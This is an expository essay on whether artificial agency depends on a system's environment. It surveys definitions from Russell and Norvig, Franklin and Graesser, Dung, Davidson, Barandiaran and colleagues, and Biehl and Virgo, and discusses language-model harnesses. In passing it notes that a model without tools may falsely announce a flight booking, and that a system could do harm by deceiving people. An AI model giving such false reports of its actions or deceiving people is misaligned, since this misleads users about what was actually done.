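# The Role of the Environment in Debates about Artificial Agency

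## What it means to say that agency depends on the environment

In artificial intelligence (AI) and much of philosophy, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. The usual candidates are people, animals, robots and some computer programs. Agency is the property or capacity that makes something an agent, and theorists disagree about what it consists in. Some locate it in how the system's parts work together, others in how the system connects to its surroundings, and others in both.

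The disagreement matters in practice because many companies now sell products as "AI agents". Most of these products combine a language model, a program trained to continue text, with ordinary software that uses the model's output to run commands, search the web or edit files. This software can change while the model stays the same. Anyone who asks whether such a product is an agent therefore has to know whether to examine the model, its surroundings or the two together.

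### Basic terms

In this debate, a system is anything with a boundary, and its environment is everything outside that boundary that supplies the system's inputs and is affected by its outputs. Inputs are whatever reaches the system from the environment, and outputs are whatever reaches the environment from the system. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "environment" in a similarly broad way, to include the computers, people and other AI systems that a group of AI agents interacts with.

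A household thermostat illustrates the remaining terms. Its input is a temperature reading and its output is a signal to a heater. Suppose it turns the heater on when the reading falls below 19 °C, turns it off when the reading rises above 21 °C, and otherwise leaves it as it is. This is the thermostat's policy, the rule by which a system's outputs depend on its inputs and its past. The past matters here because at 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last, so the thermostat needs one bit of memory. The memory, sensor and switch are part of its internal structure, which consists of the parts, states and organisation inside the boundary.

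A policy is distinct from the internal structure that produces it. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, Russell and Norvig distinguish the "agent function", a table that assigns an action to every possible history of inputs, from the "agent program", its physical implementation. In principle, one could fill in the table from outside by trying every history and recording what the system does. Their example is a vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares and registers which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. It has four possible inputs at each step, so there are sixteen possible histories of two steps and more than a million of ten. Yet one line of instructions generates the entire table by having the vacuum cleaner suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Quite different programs could generate the same table, so someone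 who knows only the policy may know very little about the system's internal structure.

When the heater warms the room, the thermostat's next reading changes. This is a feedback loop, an arrangement in which a system's outputs change what it later receives as input. The loop includes the room. If the same thermostat were connected to a heater in the house next door, its policy and internal structure would stay the same, but there would be no loop because its outputs would no longer affect its readings.

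Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, write such loops as functions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook version, in which the policy π assigns an action *a* to each state *s* of the environment. A transition function *T* yields the next state, usually with some element of chance, and a reward function *R* scores it. The new state and the reward go back to the agent, which picks another action and may use the reward to improve π. In this notation, the environment consists of *T* and *R*.

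A language model fits the same vocabulary. Its input is a stretch of text, and its output is a set of probabilities for what comes next. A sampling procedure then picks words using those probabilities. The model's policy depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that once developers freeze the weights after training, the base model does not keep learning while people use it. If a user asks a model without tools to book a flight, it may well produce the sentence "Your flight has been booked" even though no airline has a reservation.

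Developers give a language model tools by putting it inside a harness, software that supplies prompts, memory, tools and repeated calls. When the model's output contains a request, such as a database query, the harness runs it and places the result in the next prompt. An output can then change a booking system, and a later input reports what happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript, which may end with the announcement of a booking, from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database.

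A model without tools can still be part of a feedback loop. In an ordinary chat, the user reads the model's reply and responds to it, so the model's outputs affect its later inputs. Tools add loops through files, websites and other programs, and a harness can run the model through them many times with nobody watching.

### Four kinds of dependence

"Agency depends on the environment" can mean several different things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

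The claim that agency depends on the environment can mean that being an agent consists partly in a relation to an environment. We can call this constitutive dependence. Being an uncle similarly consists partly in a relation to somebody else, so examining a man's body can't settle whether he is an uncle. Someone who accepts constitutive dependence might say that a thermostat connected to the heater in its own room is a very simple agent, but that an identical thermostat connected to a heater next door is not. Franklin and Graesser (1996) commit themselves to the general claim in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, where they write that systems are agents or not "with respect to some environment".

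Agency depends causally on the environment when, at some point in a system's history, an environment caused it to become an agent or the sort of agent it is. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone removes the ball on the way back, the beetle carries on and makes the movements of plugging the nest without it. Evolution built the assumption that the ball would still be there into the beetle's behaviour, because dung balls seldom vanished in the beetle's surroundings. Training plays a comparable role for a language model.

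An environment may also be necessary to reveal that a system is an agent. This is epistemic dependence, because it concerns the evidence for agency. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, give the example of a poker game in which the best player loses through bad luck. With different cards, they would probably have won. The player had the skill, but an observer would have needed to see more hands to recognize it. Van Duijn and colleagues make a parallel point about language models, using cognitive science's distinction between competence (an underlying capacity) and performance (how the capacity shows on a given occasion). A model may fail a test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it gives to the possible answers show that it has the competence.

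Finally, whether a system counts as an agent may depend on how an observer chooses to describe it. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments*, call it "a modeling assumption" whether something has goals. For some applications it makes sense to model a drug-sniffing dog as pursuing goals, while for others it can be modeled as part of the environment. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that every judgement of agency is relative to a frame, meaning the choices an observer makes before judging. Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the perspective rather than of the system. Observer-dependence is relevant here, though it is not strictly dependence on the environment, because the observer's choice of where to draw the system's boundary determines what counts as its environment.

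Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. If agency lies wholly in the beetle's nervous system, the beetle is as much an agent in an empty jar as in a field. Its agency still came from evolution, so it depends on the environment causally but not constitutively. Agency could also depend on the environment constitutively but not causally. If it consists in a working connection to a heater and a room, a thermostat that came together by accident in a scrapyard is an agent once someone connects it, whatever its history.

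Suitable cards bring out a poker player's skill but are not part of it, so the skill depends on them only epistemically. If the loop a thermostat forms with a heater is part of what makes the thermostat an agent, that dependence is constitutive. An engineer can still learn from a wiring plan that the loop will form, before anyone switches the devices on. Observer-dependence is separate from both, since a modeller can stop treating a dog as purposive without any change in the dog's upbringing, surroundings or behaviour. One can also hold that agency is a relation to an environment while insisting that the relation exists or not regardless of what anyone says about it.

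Constitutive and epistemic dependence are the easiest pair to confuse because the same observation fits both. For example, a language model that previously only produced text might be given tools and start booking flights. One person might conclude that the tools helped create an agent, and another that they gave an existing agent something to do. The bookings alone cannot settle who is right. Van Duijn and colleagues treat this partly as a question about which system is being studied, since a capacity that the bare model lacks may arise in the larger system once the model has a harness.

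### Why the question arises in AI

Russell and Norvig give the best-known definition of an agent in AI as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person's sensors include eyes and ears, and their actuators include hands and legs. A program receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and it acts by displaying things on a screen, writing files and sending packets. The definition requires an environment but no particular internal structure. It remains a common starting point. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), for example, begins from it and characterises an agent by its environment and the actions it can take there.

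Franklin and Graesser objected that the definition is too broad. If the environment is whatever provides input and receives output, and if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, then every program is an agent. A payroll program, for example, would sense the hours people worked and act by issuing their pay. Franklin and Graesser wanted to distinguish agents from mere programs, so they concluded that at least one of the notions of environment, sensing and acting must be restricted. Their own definition adds several restrictions, including that a system's actions must affect what it senses later, which a payroll program's output normally does not do.

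Russell and Norvig knew how broad their definition was and did not mind. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when it receives "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. This fairly answers the charge that the definition is wrong, because a tool can be useless but not false. But someone who asks whether a particular language model is an agent usually wants to learn something about the model, and from this answer they learn only whether it is convenient to describe it that way.

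People who build and study language-model agents have mostly restored the restriction, often by referring to the environment. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", and the software developer Simon Willison adds that the loop should serve a goal. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) sets three minimum requirements: a lasting and measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour that involves planning over several steps, and a record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Basic chatbots don't meet the first requirement, and models that process each input afresh don't meet the third. The first requirement concerns how a system connects to its surroundings, while the other two concern what goes on inside it.

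Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) had to turn this idea into a usable test when they screened 95 candidate products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and documented 30. One condition was that a system must directly change its environment through tools, "rather than merely conversing with users". In practice this meant write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools. A model can therefore fail this condition until a developer grants it write access, even though its weights stay the same. This does not show that access to a computer is part of what agency is, because Staufer and colleagues expressly decline to define agency and use their conditions to select products for a survey. But such cases are common because, as Lin observes, one pretrained model can support qualitatively different systems depending on how developers wrap and deploy it. Anthropic accordingly treats a test of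 an "agent" as a test of the model and the harness together.

These writers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, although none of them disputes how it works. Poole and Mackworth call it an agent with its designer's preferences built in. Franklin and Graesser also count it as an agent, at the lowest end of the scale. Kagan and colleagues deny that it is an agent because it merely reacts and has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives. Miehling and colleagues exclude it because it cannot adapt when the relation between its actions and their results changes. Abel and colleagues argue that whether it is an agent depends on the frame.

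Four views of agency underlie such verdicts. On the first, a system is an agent only in relation to an environment that it senses and acts on. On the second, agency lies in the system's own organisation, in how its parts work together and process input. On the third, which descends from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance (predicting a system by treating it as rational and giving it beliefs and desires), something is an agent when treating it as one is the best way to explain its behaviour in its setting. On the fourth, which Zachary Kenton and colleagues have stated in causal terms, agents are the systems that would change their policy if they were aware that their actions affected the world differently.

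## The view that a system is an agent only in relation to an environment

Franklin and Graesser build this view into their definition of an autonomous agent as "a system situated within and a part of an environment". The system must sense this environment and keep acting on it "over time". Its actions must serve "its own agenda", and it must perform them "so as to" affect its later sensing.

### What the definition requires

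The environment need not be physical or complicated. In *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, Franklin (1997) observes that a single variable, temperature, describes a thermostat's whole environment. He also gives the example of Sumpy, a program that operates in a computer's file system. Sumpy senses by issuing commands, such as one that lists a directory's files, and acts by compressing some files and backing up others. It does this without help, which matters because Franklin and Graesser think an agent should not depend on anyone else to supply its input or to interpret and use its output.

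"Over time" means that an agent keeps operating instead of running once and stopping. Franklin traces agendas back to drives, which evolution or a designer builds in, so an agent does not have to choose its "own agenda". A thermostat's only drive is to keep the temperature within a range, and a description of this drive is just a description of the mechanism that switches the heater.

The last part of the definition requires a feedback loop. Franklin and Graesser explain that an agent's current actions only have to be capable of affecting its later sensing, which means "so as to" does not require the agent to intend that effect. Franklin adds that an agent must be "structurally coupled" to its environment, a term he takes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. He means that the agent's mechanisms must suit the environment well enough for the agent to sense what is relevant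 to its needs and act to meet them.

All of these conditions except the agenda concern how a system connects to its surroundings. The agenda concerns drives, which lie inside the system, so on this definition a suitable environment is necessary but not sufficient for agency.

### The thermostat, the payroll program and the spell checkers

A thermostat in a room it heats meets every condition in Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, and so does a bacterium. Franklin and Graesser admit that it is strange to call a thermostat an agent, but they accept the result as a risk of committing to a definition.

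The payroll program fails to qualify as an agent for two independent reasons. It has no feedback loop, and it stops after each run and "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again". A payroll program that started itself on the last day of every month would come closer to operating over time, but the wages it paid would still not affect the hours it read on its next run.

Franklin and Graesser also compare two spell checkers. The first is an accessory to a word processor that checks a document when the writer runs it, then stops. The second monitors text as someone types and corrects words immediately, so each correction changes the text it is monitoring. Franklin and Graesser say the second "might well be an agent", although it does the same task. The two checkers could even share a dictionary and a rule for choosing corrections. However, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect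 of the surroundings, because the second checker needs extra code to keep running and edit the text. If this code belongs to the checker, the two differ in their internal structure as well as in their connections to their surroundings.

Critics often complain that definitions of this kind rely on undefined terms. Miehling and colleagues repeat the complaint about "sensing", "action" and "goal". Franklin's treatment of action shows that it has some merit. He says that when a payroll program produces cheques, the user acts and the program is an instrument, like a carpenter's hammer. But he also says that only autonomous agents produce actions, so we would have to know whether the program is an agent before we could tell whether it acts. The feedback condition is more useful because we can check whether a system's outputs affect its later inputs without first deciding whether it is an agent.

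### The robot in the dark

Franklin and Graesser claim that systems are agents or not "with respect to some environment". They give the example of a robot whose only sensors are visual. In an environment without light, they say, it is not an agent, even though the robot itself may not have changed. They don't think every unfavourable environment has this effect. They still consider prisoners autonomous, for example, although prisoners cannot go where they like. A prisoner can see the cell and do things in it, while the robot can no longer sense anything.

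In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle also contest the assumption, which they find in decades of AI research, that agency is purely a property of an individual system. Franklin and Graesser's robot example illustrates one alternative, because their claim is about the robot and the place where it is, taken together.

Researchers can measure the connection that the robot loses with a quantity called empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013) explains it as the capacity of the channel that runs from a system's actions, through the environment, to its own later sensor readings. In symbols, it is the maximum of I(*A*; *S*), where *A* is the action, *S* is the later sensor reading, and I is the number of bits of information that one carries about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the system could distribute its choices among its actions.

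Suppose the robot can push a box into any of the four corners of a room, and then takes a picture. In good light, the picture always shows which corner the robot chose, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In the dark, the robot can still push the box, but every picture is black, so its empowerment is 0. If a faulty lamp lights up a random half of the pictures, the robot's empowerment is 1 bit. A thermostat wired to the heater next door also has an empowerment of 0 because, unlike the robot in the dark, it can't change the temperature of the room it's in.

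Empowerment makes the feedback condition precise and turns it into a matter of degree, but it leaves out the agenda. It measures what a system could bring about, regardless of what it does, so a robot that pushes the box around at random has the same empowerment, 2 bits, as one that is tidying up.

### Four things "is an agent" can mean

People usually call something an agent without naming an environment. They may mean that it is an agent in its current environment, or that it would be one in some possible environment, in the environment it was made for, or across many different environments. Whether Franklin and Graesser's own examples count as agents depends on which of these is meant.

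| "Is an agent" means an agent in... | Camera-only robot, now in the dark | Payroll program, now in an ordinary office |
|---|---|---|
| its present environment | No | No |
| some possible environment | Yes | Yes, if any surroundings are allowed |
| the environment it was made for | Yes | No |
| many environments | Yes, if most of them are lit | No |

When Franklin and Graesser deny that the robot in the dark is an agent, they mean in relation to its present environment. On this reading, the robot can stop being an agent when the light is turned off and become one again when it is turned back on, though the darkness may only hide its agency.

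They argue that Russell and Norvig's definition makes a much weaker claim. It counts anything that "can be viewed" as sensing and acting as an agent, so a system needs only some possible environment in which it is an agent. This is a problem because we can make up the environment. For example, an office could have a second program that runs the payroll program every minute and corrects each set of figures for any overpayment in the previous set. The payroll program would then operate more or less continually, and its outputs would affect its later inputs. A machine could do the same for a pocket calculator by typing each answer back in as the start of the next sum.

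Franklin and Graesser would reject this. They write that most ordinary programs fail to qualify as agents "regardless of how we stretch to define a suitable environment". Their agenda condition doesn't help them much, because if a thermostat's wiring amounts to a drive, a payroll program's instructions seem to amount to one too. They would do better to appeal to their requirement that nobody else feed an agent its input, since the second program plainly feeds the payroll program. But then they need to explain why a robot can be an agent if it depends on someone to switch on a lamp, while a payroll program can't be one if it depends on something to restart it. Without an explanation, nearly every program is an agent in some possible environment, and we learn almost nothing about a program by being told that it is one.

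Learning that a system is an agent in some environment tells us a little about the system, because some systems are not agents in any environment. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agency as making a difference, which requires at least two possible policies with different effects on the outside future. As a check, it calculates the empowerment of a simulated system that changes from moment to moment but only ever has one action available. The result is 0 bits over one, two and three steps. It would be 0 over any number of steps and in any environment, because a channel with only one possible input cannot carry information. A planet is a natural example of such a system, and Franklin also mentions its motion as a change that no action produces. But the requirement excludes very few systems. Even a payroll program, which prints different amounts for different people, meets it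 if we count its possible outputs as actions.

The reading that refers to the environment a system was made for probably comes closest to what people ordinarily mean. The robot was made to work in the light, where it is an agent, and the payroll program was made to work in an ordinary office, where it is not. This is also the only reading that separates the two without first choosing a range of environments. Neither is an agent in its present environment, and both can count as agents if possible environments are considered. However, applying this reading requires knowing what a system was made for. A thermostat that came together by accident in a scrapyard was not made for anything, and a general-purpose program may not have been made for anything in particular.

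Judging agency across many environments requires deciding which ones count and how many are enough. A robot that works in any lit building would do well across a range of buildings but badly across caves and the sea floor. This reading also gives specialised systems low ratings. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, give the example of a system trained for surgical suturing, which works on a scale of centimetres and would fail at planning a city. It would be odd to conclude from that failure that the system is less of an agent in the operating theatre, so this reading measures something closer to versatility than to agency.

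### Agents whose surroundings change their goals

For Franklin and Graesser, an agent needs an environment to sense and affect, but its agenda can stay the same forever. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) set a stricter standard in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They take humans and higher animals as their model cases and look for what distinguishes them, without assuming that an agent must be alive or conscious. They conclude that an agent's actions and goals always depend on three factors. Its accessible history is what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its adaptive repertoire is the set of ways it can interact with its environment, which it can extend. The external environment is everything outside the agent. The agent's actions and goals also change all three factors.

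In van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's example, a capuchin monkey starts with a goal given by nature, finding food. It learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, which adds to its history and repertoire. It may then try to crack open objects that it has never seen another monkey open. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil count this as a new goal, and they hold that forming new goals distinguishes agents from systems that merely pursue the goals they were given. A Mars rover does impressive things by itself, but it doesn't decide whether to explore.

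This criterion is much stricter than Franklin and Graesser's. A thermostat does not qualify because it never acquires a new goal. Single-celled organisms do not qualify either, because their responses, according to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, seem to depend entirely on the kind of organism they are and not on their individual histories. The two researchers also conclude that the language models of the time did not qualify.

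The weak point is the notion of a new goal. The monkey's interest in cracking open unfamiliar objects could be a means to its old goal of finding food. Franklin pictures an agent's motivations as trees, each with a drive at the root that branches into goals and then subgoals. If all of an agent's goals grow from built-in drives in this way, forming a new goal may differ little from finding a new way to achieve an old one. In that case, there is some reason to say that a chess program that decides to attack the queen has also formed a goal.

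Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil nevertheless agree with Franklin and Graesser that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where it is. They discuss a 2023 experiment in which a language model controlled the characters in a small simulated town. The characters remembered what had happened to them and changed their plans accordingly, for example when one invited others to a Valentine's party. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling the characters genuine agents within the simulation, but they leave open whether the same design would work in a world like ours.

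### Dung's agency profile

The philosopher Leonard Dung gives the environment a role in his account of agency, but it does not determine whether something is an agent. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) argues that agency has five dimensions and that a system can score high on some and low on others. Together, the scores make up the system's agency profile.

A system is minimally goal-directed if it seeks out or maintains certain states in many different situations. A more demanding form of goal-directedness requires it to represent how valuable various outcomes are and how its actions lead to them, and to choose accordingly. A system is autonomous if it can start behaving without someone deliberately activating it, and more so if it relies on learning instead of built-in knowledge. It has efficacy if its goal-directed behaviour affects the world directly, not through someone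 else. Planning depends on how far ahead the system can look, and even the minimal form requires it to have learned that some things are worth getting because they lead to others. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Dung thinks a system has this ability if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

Combining Dung's remarks about reinforcement learning and video games gives a profile of a program that has learned to play a video game. Dung also describes people with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move except to communicate with their eyes.

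| Dimension | Game-playing program | Person with locked-in syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | At least minimal: it pursues reward | High |
| Autonomy | At least minimal: it acts without prompting | High |
| Efficacy | Low: its world is virtual | None |
| Planning | At least minimal: it gives up reward now for more later | High |
| Intentionality | Doubtful | High |

Dung says that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By this standard, neither the program nor the person has more agency than the other, since the program scores higher on efficacy and the person on everything else. Dung thinks sufficiently complex language models without tools have the goal of predicting text accurately. But they do nothing until someone prompts them and rely on people to act on their output, so they lack both autonomy and efficacy.

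For Dung, only goal-directedness is essential to agency. A robot that moved at random could knock over furniture without anyone's help, but Dung would not call it an agent because it has no goals. Someone with locked-in syndrome, however, remains an agent even without efficacy. The environment can therefore change how much agency a system has in one respect, its efficacy, but losing that efficacy does not by itself stop the system from being an agent.

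### Does impact measure agency or power?

One may object that efficacy does not belong in such a profile. Suppose one of two identical thermostats controls a spare bedroom and the other controls a hospital's blood store. The hospital's thermostat matters much more, but it hardly seems to be more of an agent. By the same reasoning, an AI system that gains access to a bank's computers becomes more powerful, but we need not say that its agency has grown.

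The objection applies most clearly to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), which also makes efficacy a dimension of agency. It grades efficacy from 0 to 5 by how much control a system has over its environment and how consequential that environment is for human life and well-being. A system with an intermediate degree of control gets 2 in a simulation, 3 if it can affect the outside world only through people, and 4 if it acts on the physical world directly. A system with very limited control over something physical gets 3, the same as one that controls a simulation completely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this "a loose proxy for the causal power of an agent". Since they want to help regulators match safeguards to risks, causal power is a sensible thing to measure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) has a similar practical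 purpose when it discusses restricting a system's agency by limiting its affordances, the actions open to it. But neither purpose requires treating power as part of agency.

Dung does not reply to the objection directly, but his definition avoids much of it. Efficacy depends on whether a system's effects require somebody else's mediation, not on how large they are. Bacteria, for example, have some efficacy despite having very little power. An AI adviser whose recommendations a government always followed would have great power but no efficacy, because people would carry out every step. Dung points out that a system without efficacy could still do massive harm by deceiving the people it deals with.

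Dung's argument is weaker when he gives the game-playing program a lower score because its world is virtual. The program acts on that world without any human help, so by his own definition it ought to score well. The lower score seems to reflect the idea that virtual worlds matter less, which is the idea the objection is meant to challenge. His claim that people with locked-in syndrome have diminished agency is also open to dispute. If a brain implant allowed one of them to steer a wheelchair, he would have to say that it had increased their agency. A critic could say instead that it had given them a new way to use the agency they already had.

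The objection has less force against Franklin and Graesser because they do not judge a system by how much impact it has. They ask whether its actions can affect what it later senses, and both thermostats meet this condition equally. A person who answers a question by moving their eyes also meets it, since the answer affects what they hear next.

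## The view that agency lies in a system's own organisation

Many philosophers would call a person with locked-in syndrome an agent in the full sense, even though the person lacks what Dung calls efficacy. These philosophers think people are agents because of their internal organisation, which they keep wherever they go. On this view, an agent's surroundings give it things to do and sometimes stop it from doing them, but they don't make it an agent.

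### Actions and their causes

The usual starting point in philosophy is a theory that Donald Davidson set out in 1963. According to Davidson, an intentional action is an event, typically a bodily movement, that the agent's mental states cause in the right way and make reasonable from the agent's point of view. Suppose someone wants to see into a dark room and believes that flicking a switch will light it. If this desire and belief cause the person's finger to move, the person has acted for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls this the standard theory and derives from it an account of agency, on which a being can act intentionally if and only if it has "the right functional organization", so that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way.

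Davidson's example of a climber shows why the words "in the right way" are needed. The climber is holding another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip, to be rid of the weight and the danger. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips open. His mental state has caused the movement he intended, yet he hasn't done anything. If a second climber let go on purpose, the rope, the mountain and the fall could all be the same. The two cases differ in how the intention causes the hand to open, and that process takes place entirely inside the climber.

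Philosophers still disagree about what the right route is. Davidson doubted that anyone could specify it, and suggested that the theory gives only necessary conditions for agency. The route can also go wrong outside the body. In another well-known case, a nephew is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when he accidentally kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Whether he killed his uncle intentionally therefore depends partly on what happened in the street. But whether he is an agent does not depend on that, because he was steering and braking intentionally all along.

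The standard theory locates agency inside a system only if beliefs and desires are internal states of that system. Someone who thinks that having beliefs is just behaving predictably as a believer would could accept Davidson's formula without considering the system's internal states. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most supporters of the theory are realists about beliefs and desires, who think it is right to attribute beliefs to a system only if it has internal states with the right content.

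This makes the theory demanding. Davidson thought that beliefs require language, which would mean that humans are the only animals that can act intentionally. One can soften this by saying that the theory describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds that involve no beliefs.

### Three conditions for minimal agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), an influential account of a simpler kind, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue that a system is an agent if and only if it meets three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

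Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. We can call a desk, a lamp and a pen a "workplace", but only because it suits us to group them. If every system got its boundary from an observer, we would need a second observer to give the first one a boundary, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must draw its own boundary. A living cell does so by continually rebuilding the membrane that encloses it. More generally, they describe a network of processes where each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation.

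Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity and does not merely undergo what happens to it. Defining this by who supplies the energy doesn't work well, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind but still directs its flight. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, because gravity and air resistance govern a cliff diver's movement for most of the descent, just as they govern the movement of someone who fell. But the diver jumped, and so changed the conditions of the interaction with the environment.

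Barandiaran and colleagues express this with three equations. Let *S* be the state of the system and *E* the state of the environment. Each changes at a rate that depends on both:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

So far, the two sides are on a par. But *F* and *G* hold only under certain conditions, such as the diver's having solid ground underfoot. Call the conditions that the system can alter *p*. During some intervals, the system changes them in a way that depends on its own state:

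Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

An agent does this systematically and repeatedly, while the environment typically does not. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the equations often leave the modeller to choose whether to treat a quantity as a condition of the interaction or as another variable in it.

Normativity means that the system regulates its interactions according to a norm, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet doesn't do this, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The norm must also be the system's own, not one that an observer or designer applies to it. Living things have such norms because they are precarious. Some exchanges with the environment keep a cell alive and others destroy it, whether or not anyone judges them.

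The table gives Barandiaran and colleagues' verdicts on four cases, and adds the thermostat.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
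| Thermostat | No | Doubtful | No | No |

The bacterium swims by rotating its flagella, which work like propellers. It senses only whether the sugar concentration around it is rising or falling over time, not its own position or the sugar's gradient in space, and it adjusts its flagella so that the concentration tends to rise. It meets the individuality condition because its metabolism builds and repairs the cell, including the membrane. It meets the asymmetry condition because it changes its own movement through the liquid, and so what it encounters. It meets the normativity condition because the sugar feeds the metabolism that produces all this activity, so a bacterium that kept swimming the wrong way would eventually die.

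Barandiaran and colleagues specify that the bacterium's swimming depends on its metabolism. If the flagella followed the same routine whatever state the cell was in, the swimming would look more like a reflex. The researchers leave open whether reflexes count as agency.

A thermostat lacks individuality because its parts do not sustain each other. If someone removes the sensor, the switch does not decay. The thermostat arguably changes the terms of its interaction with the room when it turns the heater on, but Barandiaran and colleagues require the system as a whole to drive such changes, and they exclude a component that applies a fixed norm regardless of the rest of the system. The thermostat also has no norm of its own. The householder wants the room to be between 19 and 21 °C, but nothing bad happens to the thermostat if the room freezes. Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions therefore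 rule out the thermostat, while Franklin and Graesser count it as an agent because they allow an agenda to come from a designer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that no artificial system could meet these conditions, because none has a metabolism. This goes further than the definition, since Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. They suggest that habits or patterns of brain activity might sustain themselves in a similar way. An artificial agent's behaviour would still have to affect whether the organisation that produces it survives, which is true of few existing machines.

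### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022) describe the inside of a system mathematically in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden. Each action earns a reward, influences the next hidden state and produces a signal that carries some information about that state. The standard solution is to assign a probability to each hidden state, update the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every signal, and always choose the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

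To test a machine, one needs to know its inputs, its internal states, the rule that takes it from one state to the next, and the output it gives in each state. One then makes up a decision problem whose signals are the machine's inputs and whose actions are its outputs, and pairs each internal state with a belief about the problem's hidden state. The interpretation is consistent if every change of internal state matches the change of belief that Bayes' rule requires. If every output is also the best action given the belief, the machine can be interpreted as solving the problem. Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the problem together an agent.

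Their example has two hidden states. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that hidden state 1 is the true one. Suppose the number is 0.5. The machine then performs action 2, after which, according to the problem, the probability of state 1 is 0.45. Signal 1 has a probability of 0.9 if the hidden state is 1 and 0.4 if it is 2. If the machine receives signal 1, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of state 1 as

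(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.405 / 0.625 = 0.648.

When signal 1 arrives, the machine's own rule turns a number *m* into 9/5 − 72/(5*m* + 60). For *m* = 0.5, the result is also 0.648. If signal 2 arrives instead, the machine's rule and Bayes' rule both give 0.12.

This calculation does not include the machine's actual environment. If someone connected the inputs to a coin-tossing device, signal 1 would still take the machine from 0.5 to 0.648. It would be updating correctly on a false model of the world. Biehl and Virgo accordingly distinguish consistent beliefs from correct ones, and their test requires only consistency.

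The machine's history plays no part, for the same reason. If an engineer designed one machine and an identical one formed by accident, both would follow the same rule, so either both would pass or both would fail.

A machine without outputs can pass the part of the test that concerns beliefs. One can interpret it as modelling how its own actions affect the hidden state, although these actions exist only in the interpretation. The full test needs outputs, because it compares them with the best actions, but those outputs need not be connected to anything.

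This independence from the surroundings lets even very simple machines count as agents, because it is easy to make up a problem that suits a given machine. For any machine whose next state is fully determined by its present state and its input, one can invent a hidden state that always changes exactly as the machine's state does, and a reward of 1 for whatever output the machine gives in that state and 0 for any other output. The machine can then be read as always knowing the hidden state and always acting perfectly. A thermostat therefore counts as an agent that is always certain whether the house needs heat, and a payroll program counts as an agent too.

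We therefore learn little from a machine passing the test unless we restrict which decision problems are allowed, for instance to those that are simpler to describe than the machine. Biehl and Virgo offer their definition only as an example of what a formal answer could look like. It makes precise what it means for a system's organisation to fit a set of beliefs and goals, but it does not show that those beliefs and goals belong to the machine rather than to the person who made up the problem.

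### Architecture and adaptation

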